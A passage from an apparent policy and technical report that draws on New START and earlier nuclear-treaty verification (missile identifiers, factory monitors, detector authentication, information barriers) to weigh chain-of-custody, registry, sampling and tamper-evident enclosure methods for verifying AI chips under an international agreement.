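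The warhead count had no fixed time limit. Meanwhile, part of the team could inspect the maintenance facility, where it read the identifiers on missiles outside their silos and looked for undeclared missiles in anything large enough to hold one. The facility inspection could last up to 24 hours, or longer if both sides agreed. Both sides then completed a report, in which they could record any disagreement. The team left the country within 24 hours of returning to the airport unless it was going on to another base.

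### Identifiers that the inspected side made

The identifiers were less secure than the rest of this procedure might suggest. Under the *Annex on Inspection Activities*, the inspected country applied them itself, "using its own technology", and chose their size. It could not change an identifier later, and it had to give the other side the full list. For a missile stored in a canister, it marked the first stage and copied the identifier onto the canister. Inspectors could read the identifier only from a place an escort chose.

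Such an identifier is in effect a serial number. The annex did not require a hard-to-copy mark, like the scratches inside an IAEA metal seal, and inspectors had no reference image to compare the identifier with. If Russia had built a secret missile and given it the number of a declared one, nobody could have discovered this by reading the number.

The identifiers were useful because the database linked each number to a place. If an inspector found a number at the wrong base, or a missile whose number was not on the list, Russia would have to explain the discrepancy. Over several years, the readings also let each side follow individual missiles between silos, repair shops and depots. A side that gave two missiles the same number would have had to keep the second away from every place inspectors might visit, or make its movements fit the declared history of the first. However, inspectors could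 not compare two bases at the same moment, because the treaty allowed each side only one inspection at a time.

New START is a precedent for accepting identifiers from the inspected country as an aid to counting when other evidence supports the count. Each side had several hundred large missiles, and satellites could sometimes see them being moved. An AI chip's built-in key is much harder to copy than a number on a missile, but for NVIDIA chips in an American data center, the key would also come from the inspected country. A verifier would have much less outside evidence of a chip's movements.

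### Monitors at the factory gate

Earlier treaties counted some missiles without relying on identifiers. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. One of the banned Soviet missiles, the SS-20, had a first stage that looked much like that of the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. The Soviet Union assembled the SS-25 at Votkinsk, and satellite images could not reliably show which of the two missiles was inside a closed canister.

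The treaty therefore let up to 30 American monitors live at Votkinsk and watch the factory gate day and night. They measured vehicles large enough to carry a missile, X-rayed missile canisters and could have a limited number of them opened. Soviet monitors did the same job outside a rocket-motor plant at Magna, Utah. START I, the 1991 treaty that first cut the two countries' long-range arsenals, also provided for resident monitors, and the Americans stayed at Votkinsk until that treaty expired in December 2009.

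Monitors at a factory gate can count every missile that leaves, whatever its serial number, and so work out how many the other side should declare. Inspectors who read serial numbers years later can only check the declaration they are given. But the monitors at Votkinsk could count only the missiles made there, and the work required a team to live beside the factory for 21 years. Russia was unwilling to continue, partly because the United States was not making comparable mobile missiles, which had made the arrangement one-sided. New START required only 48 hours' notice before a missile left the factory.

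### Whether New START verified enough

The loss of the Votkinsk monitors was one of the main complaints of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute that campaigned against ratification in 2010. The foundation also objected that the treaty allowed fewer inspections than START I, relaxed the rules for mobile missiles and required the two sides to share much less of the data their missiles transmitted during test flights. Senator Kit Bond, the senior Republican on the Senate intelligence committee, argued that ten warhead counts a year would sample only two or three percent of Russia's missiles.

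| | START I | New START |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections a year | 28 | 18 |
| Sites open to American inspectors | 70 | 35 |
| Warhead-count inspections a year | 10 | Up to 10 |
| Warheads counted per missile | A fixed number for each type | The number actually on board |
| Unique identifiers | Mobile missiles only | All missiles and heavy bombers |
| Resident monitors at factories | Yes | No |

Defenders of New START replied that the fall from 28 inspections to 18 was misleading. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* explains that a Type One inspection combined a database check with a warhead count, which had taken two separate inspections under START I. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation adds that START I had covered sites in Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, whereas New START covered only those in Russia. By these figures, inspections per site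 rose from 0.4 to about 0.5 a year. But combining inspections reduced the number of times inspectors could arrive unexpectedly.

Bond's figure was about right, but a small sample can still deter cheating. Suppose Russia had put undeclared warheads on one missile in twenty. Ten random counts in a year would have had a 40% chance of finding at least one of those missiles, and thirty counts over three years a 79% chance. Edward Warner, who represented the US defense secretary in the negotiations, made the deterrence argument to the Senate, testifying that each side would know the other had a significant ability to uncover discrepancies, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Inspection Regime is the Key to New Start*.

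Counting the warheads on one missile could show that Russia's figure for that missile was false, but not that Russia had broken the limit of 1,550, because New START let each country distribute its warheads among its missiles as it liked. START I's inspectors could establish less. They checked only that a missile carried no more than the fixed number of warheads for its type, so a missile with fewer passed, even if the inspected country could quickly add more.

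Heritage had a stronger case on missiles that Russia might not declare at all. START I allowed special inspections at up to 40% of the bases involved after mobile missiles returned from exercises, and the monitors at Votkinsk separately counted new missiles produced there. Identifiers on every missile didn't replace either measure, because Russia made the identifiers and an undeclared missile could lack one. New START's inspections of declared missiles and their warheads seem to have been at least as good as those they replaced, but the United States depended more than before on satellites and other intelligence to detect undeclared missiles.

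### Suspension and expiry

For nine years, the United States and Russia used nearly all the inspections that New START allowed. The combined quota was 36 a year, and the US State Department counted 328 inspections in total. The two countries stopped inspections in March 2020 because of the Covid-19 pandemic. They extended the treaty for five years in 2021 but never resumed inspections.

In August 2022, after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia used the treaty's exemption clause to declare all its facilities temporarily exempt from inspection. It complained that Western sanctions made it hard for its own inspectors to travel. The *Article-by-Article Analysis* had described such exemptions to senators as infrequent and meant for exceptional circumstances, such as a natural disaster at a base or an air base's involvement in military operations.

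In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START. Russia stopped sharing its data but said it would stay within the numerical limits. The United States responded that year by withholding its own data and most notifications. The satellites still worked, but neither side had a current declaration from the other to check the images against. In its report on 2024, the State Department said that Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit at times, and that it could not establish whether Russia had complied throughout the year.

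The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 and could not be extended again. In *(Just Like) New START is Over*, an episode of their arms control podcast, Lewis and Stein (2026) mention reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. If there was such a deal, the talks don't seem to have got far. Exactly six months after the expiry, the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that Moscow had offered to keep the limits for a time and that Washington had declined because it wanted a better agreement that included China. The newspaper's source knew of no talks under way. In *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, DeCamp (2026) reports that the Kremlin's spokesman complained in late September that negotiations should have begun "yesterday".

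No treaty has replaced New START, and neither the United States nor Russia now has the right to inspect the other's missiles. On 19 November 2026 Presidents Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Experts cited in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi, Putin hold first-ever three-way talks* (2026) expected no major breakthrough, and the leaders' joint statement contained no steps towards limiting arsenals. China's position may have changed, however. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) points out that Xi's own statement did not repeat China's usual condition for arms control talks, that the United States and Russia first make deep cuts.

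## Chain of custody and equipment that both sides must trust

New START's inspectors relied on a neutron detector to confirm that an object on a missile was not a warhead. The detector had an electronic counter and could remain in the inspected country for months between inspections. Russia had to consider that an American detector might record more than it displayed, and the United States had to consider that a Russian one might show a low count regardless of what was in front of it.

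The treaty dealt with this through joint custody. Under the *Annex on Inspection Activities*, the inspected country could store equipment at the airport in containers that carried the inspecting country's locks and seals. Representatives of both countries had to be present whenever anyone accessed it.

### Authentication and certification

Authentication assures the inspectors that an instrument's reports are true, while certification assures the inspected party that the same instrument leaks no secrets. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) adds that certification also assures the inspected party that the instrument is safe to use near a nuclear weapon.

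The two sides' checks on an instrument conflict. Inspectors want to take it apart after a measurement, when it may still hold secret data. The inspected party wants to take it apart beforehand, which Vavrek and colleagues call a prime opportunity for tampering.

New START's rules were a compromise. When American inspectors supplied the detectors, they had to send copies to Russia 30 days before an inspection. Russia then had eight hours to examine the detectors the inspectors planned to use, and could partly dismantle them, with an inspector watching.

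If both countries agreed that Russia could supply the detectors, Russia had to give the Americans one of each model to buy or examine, with documents explaining its design. The Americans had 30 days to accept or refuse. Russia then brought one to three sets to each airport, where American specialists could partly dismantle them without damage and seal the cases. On later visits, inspectors examined the seals, chose which of the stored sets to use and had up to four hours to check that it worked. For a routine check, they took two readings of the natural background, which could differ by no more than 30% of their average. They also tested the detector with a neutron source at most once every two years.

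Choosing among identical sets helps because the supplier doesn't know which one the inspectors will use. A stricter scheme would let the inspectors choose one unit for the measurement and take all the others home to dismantle. A single rigged unit among ten would then escape examination only if the inspectors chose it for the measurement, a one-in-ten chance. The same calculation applies to Aumann and Lindell's protocol. The scheme also works in reverse, with the inspectors supplying ten units and the inspected party choosing. Either way, the examiners must be able to recognise a rigged unit when they open it.

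Vavrek and colleagues note that New START's authentication consisted mainly of checking that the detector responded to neutrons, with little or no testing of the counter's software for tampering. They propose a more searching test. Before handing over an instrument, inspectors run it through a secret sequence of random settings, such as detector voltage and measuring time, and record the results. When they get it back, they repeat the sequence. Radioactive decay is random, so the results never match exactly. For a gamma-ray detector that sorts its counts into *J* energy channels, they calculate

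χ²/ν = (1/*J*) × Σ (*p* − *p*′)² / (*p* + *p*′),

where *p* and *p*′ are the counts in one channel before and after, and the sum runs over all the channels. A value near 1 means that the two results differ about as much as chance would explain. A much larger value raises an alarm.

In a trial on a detector with 1,024 channels, the method caught both kinds of tampering that the team tried, though both were fairly simple. It tests hardware, firmware and software together, whereas a hash covers only the files selected for hashing. But the method detects only changes since the first run, so it misses any flaw that was in the instrument from the start.

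### Instruments that answer yes or no

A treaty that limited warheads themselves, including those in storage, would need more revealing measurements than New START's neutron counts. Such measurements could expose secrets, because the radiation from a warhead depends on the amount and arrangement of its plutonium and uranium. Philippe, Barak and Glaser (2015) describe the problem as convincing someone that an object is a nuclear weapon without giving away anything else.

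Since the early 1990s, researchers have tried to do this with information barriers, which process the secret measurement internally and display only pass or fail. Some check for agreed attributes, such as a minimum amount of plutonium. Others compare the object with a template, which is a measurement of a warhead that both sides accept as genuine, perhaps because inspectors picked the warhead at random from a deployed missile.

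The United States, Russia and the IAEA developed an attribute system together under the Trilateral Initiative (1996–2002). *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) reports that the American equipment built to support it measured six attributes, using four computers to collect the data and a fifth to combine them. A successor ran on Windows XP. Few of the designers achieved the simplicity that most of them had praised. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) reports that the initiative lost political momentum while the problem of authenticating the equipment was still unresolved. Britain and Norway later built simpler prototypes and published the schematics and software.

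Kütt and Glaser concluded that thirty years of work had produced no system that both satisfied a host enough for it to allow measurements on real warheads and gave inspectors high confidence in the result. Letting inspectors examine the equipment afterwards might provide that confidence.

Cankaya uses this history to argue against relying on mutually trusted chips. He quotes "one review" as saying there is "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities in an electronic system". The quotation appears to come from *Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads* (Kemp, Danagoulian and colleagues, 2016), which he links beside it. That paper proposes a way to protect the secret data from a warhead measurement without relying on electronics or software, so Kemp and his colleagues had a reason to stress the weakness of methods that do.

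Later work supports the judgment, although the field is small and some researchers appear more than once. Vavrek, who had worked with Kemp, still called authentication an open problem in 2024 while proposing a test for electronic instruments. Kütt and Glaser, from a different group, blamed the failure of information barriers on a lack of trust in electronics. But the judgment is about proof, and a verifier facing a covert adversary can accept weaker evidence.

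### Simpler electronics, or none

Kütt and Glaser built an information barrier around an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. Its processor was designed in the 1970s and has about 4,200 transistors, all of which enthusiasts have mapped. Kütt and Glaser thought it implausible that anyone had planted a flaw in it back then to defeat a warhead inspection system that did not yet exist. Their prototype records 262,144 gamma rays in two to three minutes, sorts them into twelve energy bands and compares the totals with a template. It could detect subtle differences between radiation sources.

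*Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) describes a circuit with no digital processors, built from about 500 separate components, such as resistors and transistors, each large enough for inspectors to X-ray or cut open. The circuit counts neutrons that have passed through an object. Different isotopes absorb neutrons of different energies, and slower neutrons arrive later, so the number arriving within an agreed interval depends on which isotopes are present. A row of lights displays the count. Only 15 of the components carry the full, potentially secret signal.

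The team tested the circuit with highly enriched uranium in place of a genuine warhead part and depleted uranium in place of a fake. Repeated measurements of the enriched uranium agreed, and the depleted uranium gave a different result. Kowitt and colleagues acknowledge that someone could still substitute a component in the factory or during shipping. They also leave open how to authenticate the detector, cables and neutron source.

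Their design includes a physical form of encryption, which *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (Engel and Danagoulian, 2019) had already shown to be feasible. The host places a uranium foil of undisclosed thickness in the beam. Inspectors measure the reference object and the candidate through the same foil and check that the counts match. Because they don't know the foil's thickness, they cannot infer the object's design from the counts.

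Kemp and colleagues had proposed a related method using gamma rays. *Researchers develop a 'physical cryptography' for secure and accurate accounting* (Murphy, 2016) reports that in simulations a pair of 21-second measurements detected a standard set of fake warheads more than 99.9% of the time. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) showed in the laboratory that detectors without electronics could confirm that two objects were identical without revealing their shape or composition.

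The detector itself could also be a fake, so Philippe and d'Errico made a passive sensor based on a physical unclonable function (PUF), a random feature of an object that can be measured but that the object's maker cannot reproduce (*A physical unclonable neutron sensor for nuclear arms control inspections*, 2020).

These methods reduce the need to trust electronics, but the ones that compare objects create a new custody problem. According to *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, the reference warhead must be present at every comparison, and inspectors must be confident of where it came from. Inspectors therefore have to maintain continuity of knowledge about that warhead between visits, probably with seals and cameras.

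### The AI chip as a measuring instrument

An attesting AI chip is also a measuring instrument, since it measures its own software and reports the result. Often one party has designed the chip and another holds it. A Chinese company that runs NVIDIA chips would need certification that the American designer had not included a way to steal its AI models. An American verifier would need authentication, because the company has had sole custody of the chips. If the data center were American and the verifier Chinese, the verifier would have to distrust both the designer and the holder.

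New START's methods do not transfer easily to AI chips. A neutron detector could stay in a sealed box until both sides met to use it, but an AI chip is worth having only if it runs most of the time. Each airport had at most three sets of Russian detectors, whereas NVIDIA ships data center GPUs by the million. AI chips also cannot be kept simple. An H100 has about 80 billion transistors, some 19 million times as many as the processor in an Apple IIe, and its owner needs the computing power that this complexity provides.

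Cankaya therefore proposes that the prover and the verifier each process the evidence on their own hardware, instead of looking for a digital chip that both can trust. No result would leave the building unless their machines' outputs matched. Both sides would monitor the output through an optical splitter, in which fused strands of glass copy the signal from one fibre into two. Inspectors can check a splitter with a microscope because it contains no logic. For a destructive examination, they could swap in a spare and take the original to a laboratory. A machine rigged to give wrong answers could still leak information one bit at a time, so the parties would agree in advance how many faults to tolerate.

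This would reduce the damage a dishonest chip could do, but both sides would still need to know that nobody had replaced the splitters or the processors. Cankaya says a full design must secure every stage of the hardware's life and leaves the details for later work.

### From design to disposal

Arms control negotiators in the 1980s settled on tracking each missile from the day it enters the accounts until it is eliminated or converted, which Mayhew and colleagues call the lifecycle principle. No treaty has done this for AI chips, though Baker and colleagues list chain-of-custody checks among the mechanisms an AI agreement could use. The table shows how nuclear practice might apply at each stage.

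| Stage | What would preserve custody | What a break would cost |
|---|---|---|
| Design | A hash of the final layout, lodged with the verifier | Every chip of that design is suspect |
| Fabrication | Monitors or cameras that count silicon wafers in and chips out | The number of chips is uncertain and the batch is suspect |
| Packaging | Witnesses when the maker installs keys and identifiers | Reports from the whole batch may be forgeries |
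| Server assembly | A list matching chips to servers, and seals on the finished servers | Inspectors must open the affected servers |
| Shipping | Sealed crates and a check on arrival | Inspectors must examine the whole crate, and missing chips may be in use elsewhere |
| Installation | Witnesses who record each chip's position and first report | Nobody can say where the chip is until the next full count |
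| Repair | A log of each opening, new seals and custody of the failed part | One server is suspect, and the "failed" chip may be working elsewhere |
| Disposal | Witnessed destruction | The chip may still be running |

A break in the chain of custody at the design stage affects every chip of that type, while a break during repair usually affects one server. But the early stages are the hardest to observe, because chip designers and factories guard their methods closely and many of NVIDIA's chips are made in Taiwan, which would have to admit Chinese monitors if China were the verifier.

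Counting chips at a factory would also be harder than counting missiles at Votkinsk. A standard silicon wafer has room for about sixty chips the size of an H100, and some will be defective. A factory could write off working chips as defective and sell them later, so monitors would have to track the rejects too. A chip also fits in a pocket, so monitors could not rely on measuring vehicles at the gate.

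Keys must be installed with particular care, because no later examination of a chip would reveal that someone had kept a copy of its secret key. Witnesses could watch the maker install the keys, but they would also have to authenticate the machine that generates the keys. A chip with a PUF could instead derive its key from tiny variations in its own circuits, so the key would never need to exist outside the chip. The verifier would still need assurance that the chip had no hidden way to disclose it.

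Once the chips have trustworthy keys, attestation makes the later stages easier. When a crate arrives, the verifier can send a challenge to every chip in it. Correct replies show that all the keys have arrived, and the condition of the seals is evidence of whether anyone opened the servers in transit.

Repairs would probably break custody most often. In a cluster of many thousands of chips, some fail regularly, and a data center would lose money if its technicians had to wait for an inspector before opening a server. They could make the repair on camera and store the failed chip under both sides' seals until the next visit. A dead chip cannot respond to an attestation challenge, so it needs an identifier that inspectors can read from the outside. Inspectors would also need this identifier at disposal, to confirm that the chip being shredded is the one on their list.

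### Registries and their gaps

A chip registry would combine these records. It would list each chip's identifier, public key, owner and location, and be updated whenever any of these changed. It would serve the same purpose for chips as New START's database did for missiles. Owners who did not want a rival state to know where all their chips are could submit a hash of each entry combined with a secret random number, so that nobody could guess the contents, and reveal only the entries that inspectors selected.

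Chips have one advantage over missiles here, since a verifier could challenge every registered chip at once. An owner who had registered one working chip under two identities would have trouble answering both challenges. However, an owner who had extracted a key could use another device to answer, and challenging every chip at once would briefly interrupt valuable work.

A registry also contains only what people enter in it, so if a factory never reports a chip, nothing in the registry will show that it is missing. The verifier would have to detect the omission by comparing the entries with the factory's use of wafers and memory, or with sales and customs records.

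The problem is worse for the millions of chips that companies bought before any registry existed. Inspectors could record those chips and seal the servers, but the chain of custody would start only that day. The nearest nuclear precedent is South Africa, which dismantled its weapons before asking anyone to verify that it had done so. Mayhew and colleagues describe how South Africa gave the IAEA access "any time, anywhere", so that inspectors could reconstruct the programme's history and check that the declaration was complete. A late registry would need a similar reconstruction across many companies and countries, and chips are easier to resell than enriched uranium.

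### Destroying some chips to check the rest

Custody records cannot show whether a chip was sound when it left the factory. To find out, inspectors could choose chips at random, strip them down layer by layer, photograph each layer with an electron microscope and compare the pictures with the design. Destroying one in every 10,000 of the chips NVIDIA shipped in 2023 would cost little compared with the value of the rest: about 400 chips, or $12 million at $30,000 each. Inspectors would need to examine more chips to detect a smaller fraction of altered ones.

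Interpreting the scans is the difficult part. Baker and colleagues list checking a scanned layout against the chip's original design description as an unsolved research problem. Kowitt and colleagues think no current technique can rule out undeclared logic among even millions of transistors. Cankaya adds that researchers have demonstrated malicious alterations that electron microscopes would almost certainly miss. A scan shows the circuits but not necessarily the firmware, which inspectors would have to check separately.

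Comparing pictures of a chip with its design would also expose the maker's most valuable trade secrets. To protect them, the parties might have a computer make the comparison and release only a yes or a no. That computer would be an information barrier, and weapons researchers have failed to agree on far simpler ones. Inspectors could avoid using the design by comparing randomly chosen chips with one another, as in the template method for warheads. This might reveal a few altered chips in an otherwise unaltered batch, but not a flaw that the designer had put in every chip.

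Scanning works best on new chips. Chips from one batch should be nearly identical, so if inspectors take their sample at the factory and immediately seal the rest, a clean result is evidence about the whole batch. After two years in an owner's building, any of the chips could have been altered individually, so a clean sample would suggest only that the owner had not altered a large share of them.

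## Putting seals on chips, servers and racks

An AI chip is harder to seal than a cylinder of uranium because, unlike the cylinder, it needs power, cooling and data cables, and technicians have to reach it for repairs. *Part II*, the technical volume of a report for Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), discusses security boundaries ranging from one chip to a whole data center. The choice of boundary determines what a seal protects and how often technicians have to break it.

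### From the chip to the room

| Place | What a seal there protects | What stays exposed | How inspectors check it | When normal work breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip package | The chip's circuits and the memory beside them | Power supply, data leaving the package, the chip's location | With a microscope, or through a sensor in the package | Hardly ever, because technicians replace the whole package |
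| Circuit board | The chip, its power regulators and the wiring between them | Connectors and cooling | By comparing photographs, or through a sensor in the cover | When a part on the board fails |
| Server | Several boards, their CPUs and network cards | Network cables, power, air or coolant | By reading seals on the lid | When any part inside fails |
| Rack | Dozens of chips and the cables between them | Cables to other racks, power, coolant | By reading seals on doors and panels | Every few weeks |
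| Room | All the equipment and its arrangement | Outside data lines, power, coolant pipes | By watching the entrances | Many times a day |

A seal on the chip package can go on before the chip reaches assemblers and shippers, and getting under it would probably require advanced laboratory equipment. But the seal protects very little, because the chip would still have to encrypt all data leaving the package and the owner could still move the chip elsewhere.

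Cooling makes small enclosures difficult. NVIDIA's B200 chip gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat. A seal between the chip and its cooler must be very thin and conduct heat well, so Petrie and Aarne also consider enclosing the cooler and letting the heat out through the enclosure's boundary. An air-cooled server needs air holes, which they suggest filling with metal foam that leaves no straight path to the inside. In a liquid-cooled server, the coolant could circulate in a closed loop inside the enclosure and pass its heat to a second loop outside.

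Larger enclosures are quicker to design because they can follow the standard dimensions of a server tray or rack instead of fitting one model of chip. However, anyone who gets through a rack's enclosure can reach dozens of chips, and a larger surface has more room for flaws.

Some owners may want shielded racks for their own security. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which sets out measures to protect valuable AI models from theft, specifies shielded enclosures for the racks that process those models. A verifier would still have to add its own seals, because the owner would hold the keys to the rack doors.

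*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates joint monitoring of a data center's entrances as feasible within two years, since the existing fences and cameras would probably be sufficient. That would leave the data lines as the main gap. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes network taps on every line between the cluster and the outside. The design does not deal with hidden transmitters or undeclared cables, and assumes that someone is already monitoring the building for them.

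A verifier could seal several levels at once. Petrie and Aarne think this is probably worthwhile, because a sealed server makes it harder to reach a sealed chip with tools.

### Comparing a seal with its picture

The simplest technique is to place a passive seal across the joint between a server's lid and its case. Inspectors would photograph the random features of the seal's surface, photograph them again on the next visit, and use software to compare the two pictures, much as they do with the IAEA's newest passive seal.

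Inspectors could also photograph the circuit board itself. *SoK*, a survey by Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor presented at USENIX Security in 2025, describes systems that record a board's colours, textures and part markings with an ordinary camera. X-rays can also show the insides of components and the wiring between the board's layers.

The reference picture can come from a trusted sample of the same design or from an earlier inspection of the same board. An earlier picture is easier to obtain, but comparing against it would miss anything the manufacturer had already altered. A trusted sample avoids this problem, but even unaltered boards of the same design differ slightly. The software has to ignore these differences, along with dust and ageing, and still detect a small added component.

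Photographing a server's boards would also disrupt a working data center, because the inspector would have to shut down the server and break its seal. It therefore makes more sense as a follow-up when a seal looks doubtful than as a routine check.

Another possibility is to fingerprint the working chip. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) describes a method that recognised individual GPUs with up to 100% accuracy in small tests. The method could show that a reply came from a particular chip even if the owner had copied the chip's key. However, small tests are weak evidence that it would work in a large cluster, where 100,000 chips form about five billion pairs that it must tell apart.

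### A mesh that erases keys

Unlike a passive seal, an active enclosure reacts to tampering at once. Makers of cryptographic modules, the devices in which banks and others keep their most valuable keys, have used active enclosures for decades.

*Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance*, by Immler, Obermaier and colleagues, describes an enclosure made for an IBM module. The manufacturer wraps the circuit board in a flexible film with four layers of fine conducting tracks, no more than 0.3 millimetres apart on the most sensitive layer, and embeds the wrapped board in hard, opaque resin. A circuit inside continuously measures the resistance of the tracks. The module stores its keys in memory that needs power to retain its contents. If someone cuts a track, the resistance changes and the circuit erases the keys.

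For an AI chip, the key erased in a break-in could be the one that signs attestation reports. A verifier abroad would then learn of the break-in because the chip could no longer answer a challenge. The owner could offer an innocent explanation if one chip stops responding, but would have to produce the chip for examination.

The battery is the weak point of this design. It has to power the sensor from the factory on, including during transport, when heat, cold or vibration can set off a false alarm. Suppliers therefore ship such modules by priority delivery in insulated boxes with gel packs. IBM specified an operating range of only 10 to 35 °C. When the battery runs out, the module loses its keys and nobody can verify it anymore.

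According to Petrie and Aarne, only four devices on sale in 2025, from IBM and a company called Private Machines, had the highest rating under FIPS 140, the US standard for cryptographic modules. Nobody had publicly broken any of them, although researchers had broken an older IBM model. The makers publish little about how the protections work. This secrecy may help a bank that uses the devices, but in an arms agreement it would prevent a rival state's inspectors from authenticating the protections.

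### A cover that contains the key

In a 2019 paper in the cryptographic hardware journal TCHES, Immler and colleagues replaced the battery with a physical unclonable function (PUF). The cover is the PUF, and a circuit underneath measures it to calculate the key.

The cover is a flexible printed circuit with two layers of 16 electrodes each, which cross at 256 places. Each crossing acts as a small capacitor, a component that stores electric charge. Its capacitance, the amount of charge it holds at a given voltage, depends on the exact width and roughness of the tracks, which the manufacturer cannot control precisely. The circuit measures 128 differences in capacitance between neighbouring crossings, and these differences are mostly random.

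At the factory, the circuit measures the cover for the first time and derives a key from the differences. It encrypts the device's sensitive data with this key and then discards the key. It keeps only helper data for correcting small errors in later measurements.

Each time the device starts, the circuit checks the electrodes for breaks and short circuits. It then repeats the measurement, corrects the errors, recalculates the key and unlocks the data. While the device is running, the circuit monitors the cover and wipes the unlocked data if the readings change too much. A break-in while the device is off damages the cover, so the circuit cannot calculate the right key at the next start.

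The security of the key depends on how hard the differences are to guess. If they follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the circuit sorts them into steps of width Δ, each difference contributes about

*H* = log₂((σ/Δ) × √(2π*e*))

bits of unpredictability. The team measured 115 covers and found a σ of 29.6 femtofarads (a femtofarad is a millionth of a billionth of a farad). With steps of 3.4 femtofarads, *H* comes to 5.2 bits, and the 128 differences together give about 665 bits. Wider steps, which the circuit needs to tolerate changes in temperature, reduce this to about 530. Neighbouring differences were also slightly related, which lowers the total somewhat further. Common encryption keys have 128 or 256 bits, so there is plenty left over for correcting errors.

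The researchers then drilled holes in several covers. A hole 0.3 millimetres wide cuts at least one electrode in each layer. Cutting one in the first layer affects 16 of the 128 differences, and cutting one in the second affects eight. One difference is common to both, so the hole spoils at least 23. The researchers conservatively counted each as 3.46 bits, so an attacker would have to guess about 80 bits, or up to a million billion billion combinations. The team had to switch off the check for broken electrodes to study the effect on the key, because that check would have detected the holes on its own.

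When the team repaired the damage to the cover under conditions that favoured the attacker, enough of the key survived to make guessing the rest feasible, although a separate measurement of the cover would still have revealed the tampering. The designers ran these tests themselves and considered only holes of at least 0.3 millimetres. Immler and colleagues don't claim that the cover would stop every attack, and they recommend materials that are harder to repair.

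Three covers worked from −20 to +60 °C. To simulate ageing, the team repeatedly dried covers at up to 110 °C and then exposed them to damp air at 90 °C. Most readings returned almost exactly to their original values. The exceptions were in the folded edges, which the team had left unsecured so it could remove the covers for measurement. The result is encouraging because the Puck aged badly, darkening on the shelf within months, but a few cycles in an oven don't show that a cover would last several years in a data center.

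The cover would need more development before it could be used on an AI chip. The prototype was 140 millimetres square and had space for a heatsink underneath, but the researchers did not test it with a chip drawing anywhere near 1,200 watts. Nobody, including the owner, can service the device inside. Immler and colleagues mention that an ageing device could be given a new reference measurement in the field. Under an arms agreement, that function would have to require the verifier's consent, because an owner who could register a new cover without it might replace the old one.

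A damaged cover can stop a chip from signing reports, but stopping it from computing is harder. The designers would have to encrypt something the chip needs to run, such as its firmware. Petrie and Aarne point out that the owner could unlock all its altered chips by obtaining this firmware just once, perhaps from one disloyal employee of the manufacturer.

### The flexHEG enclosure

Petrie and Aarne propose the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, which has two parts. A "guarantee processor" monitors what an AI chip does and checks it against agreed rules, which the parties can update. A "secure enclosure" surrounds the chip and the processor so that the owner cannot tamper with either.

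They think a tamper-evident enclosure is enough for checking compliance, provided an owner could not tamper with many devices undetected. Promises about the future need a stronger safeguard, because a state that openly left the agreement could remove the guarantee processors and keep using the chips. To prevent this, the enclosure would have to destroy the chip when someone broke in. A surge from charged capacitors could do this and might suit existing chips, whereas permanent fuses throughout the circuits would require a new chip design.

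In April 2025 the enclosure was still a plan. Petrie and Aarne estimated that adapting existing tamper-evidence methods to data center chips would take 2 to 10 person-years, and that owners could deploy the results in one to three years. They wanted the project to begin with a study of how data centers do maintenance and ideally to end with a red-team test, in which outside experts try to defeat the design. They estimated that the whole flexHEG programme would cost $10 million to $100 million.

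In *flexHEG*, a talk given two months earlier, Dalrymple (2025) was confident that programmers could produce software with no exploitable bugs but less sure about securing hardware against physical attack. The proposed design surrounds the processor with sensors for heat, mechanical force and electrical interference, and adds noise to mask any signals that leak out. Dalrymple argued that because every volume has a surface, it should be possible to list and block every way in or out. This suggests the problem can be solved, but someone still has to make the list. Dalrymple divided the work into six smaller problems and acknowledged that not all had been solved.

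Petrie and Aarne think that states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, and that outsiders can't easily estimate what this would cost per device. That cost affects how much protection the enclosures provide. They would add little if a state found a method that technicians could repeat in minutes. But if each chip took weeks of laboratory work, a state could alter a handful, not the thousands it would need for a secret training run.

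Progress since then is hard to judge from public information. Petrie and Aarne mention sending radio waves through the enclosure and watching for changes in the echoes. Shaygan Tabar, Kortz and colleagues (2025), who worked on this method for computer cases, warn that moving fans can change the signal even without tampering. The company TamperSec is developing enclosures specifically for AI hardware. In a job advertisement that jonathan h posted on the forum LessWrong, it says its product prevents even nanometre-scale modifications to chips. Nobody seems to have published a red-team test of this or any other enclosure for AI chips.

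Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG to be ready for large-scale use by 2027, which now looks unlikely. *AI Security Priorities* (July 2026) listed a related device, a tamper-proof module that would store and run an AI model, as something researchers still needed to develop.

### Criticism of tamper detection on circuit boards

Harrison and colleagues doubt that much of the research on detecting altered circuit boards addresses the right problem. They reviewed more than fifty attacks and concluded that better design and careful implementation would have prevented most of them. In the designs they recommend, the chips on a board authenticate one another and encrypt the data they exchange. A device attached to the wiring, however small, then cannot read the data or change it without detection. The attacker has to attack the inside of a chip instead, where the features are between a hundred and a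 million times smaller than those on the board.

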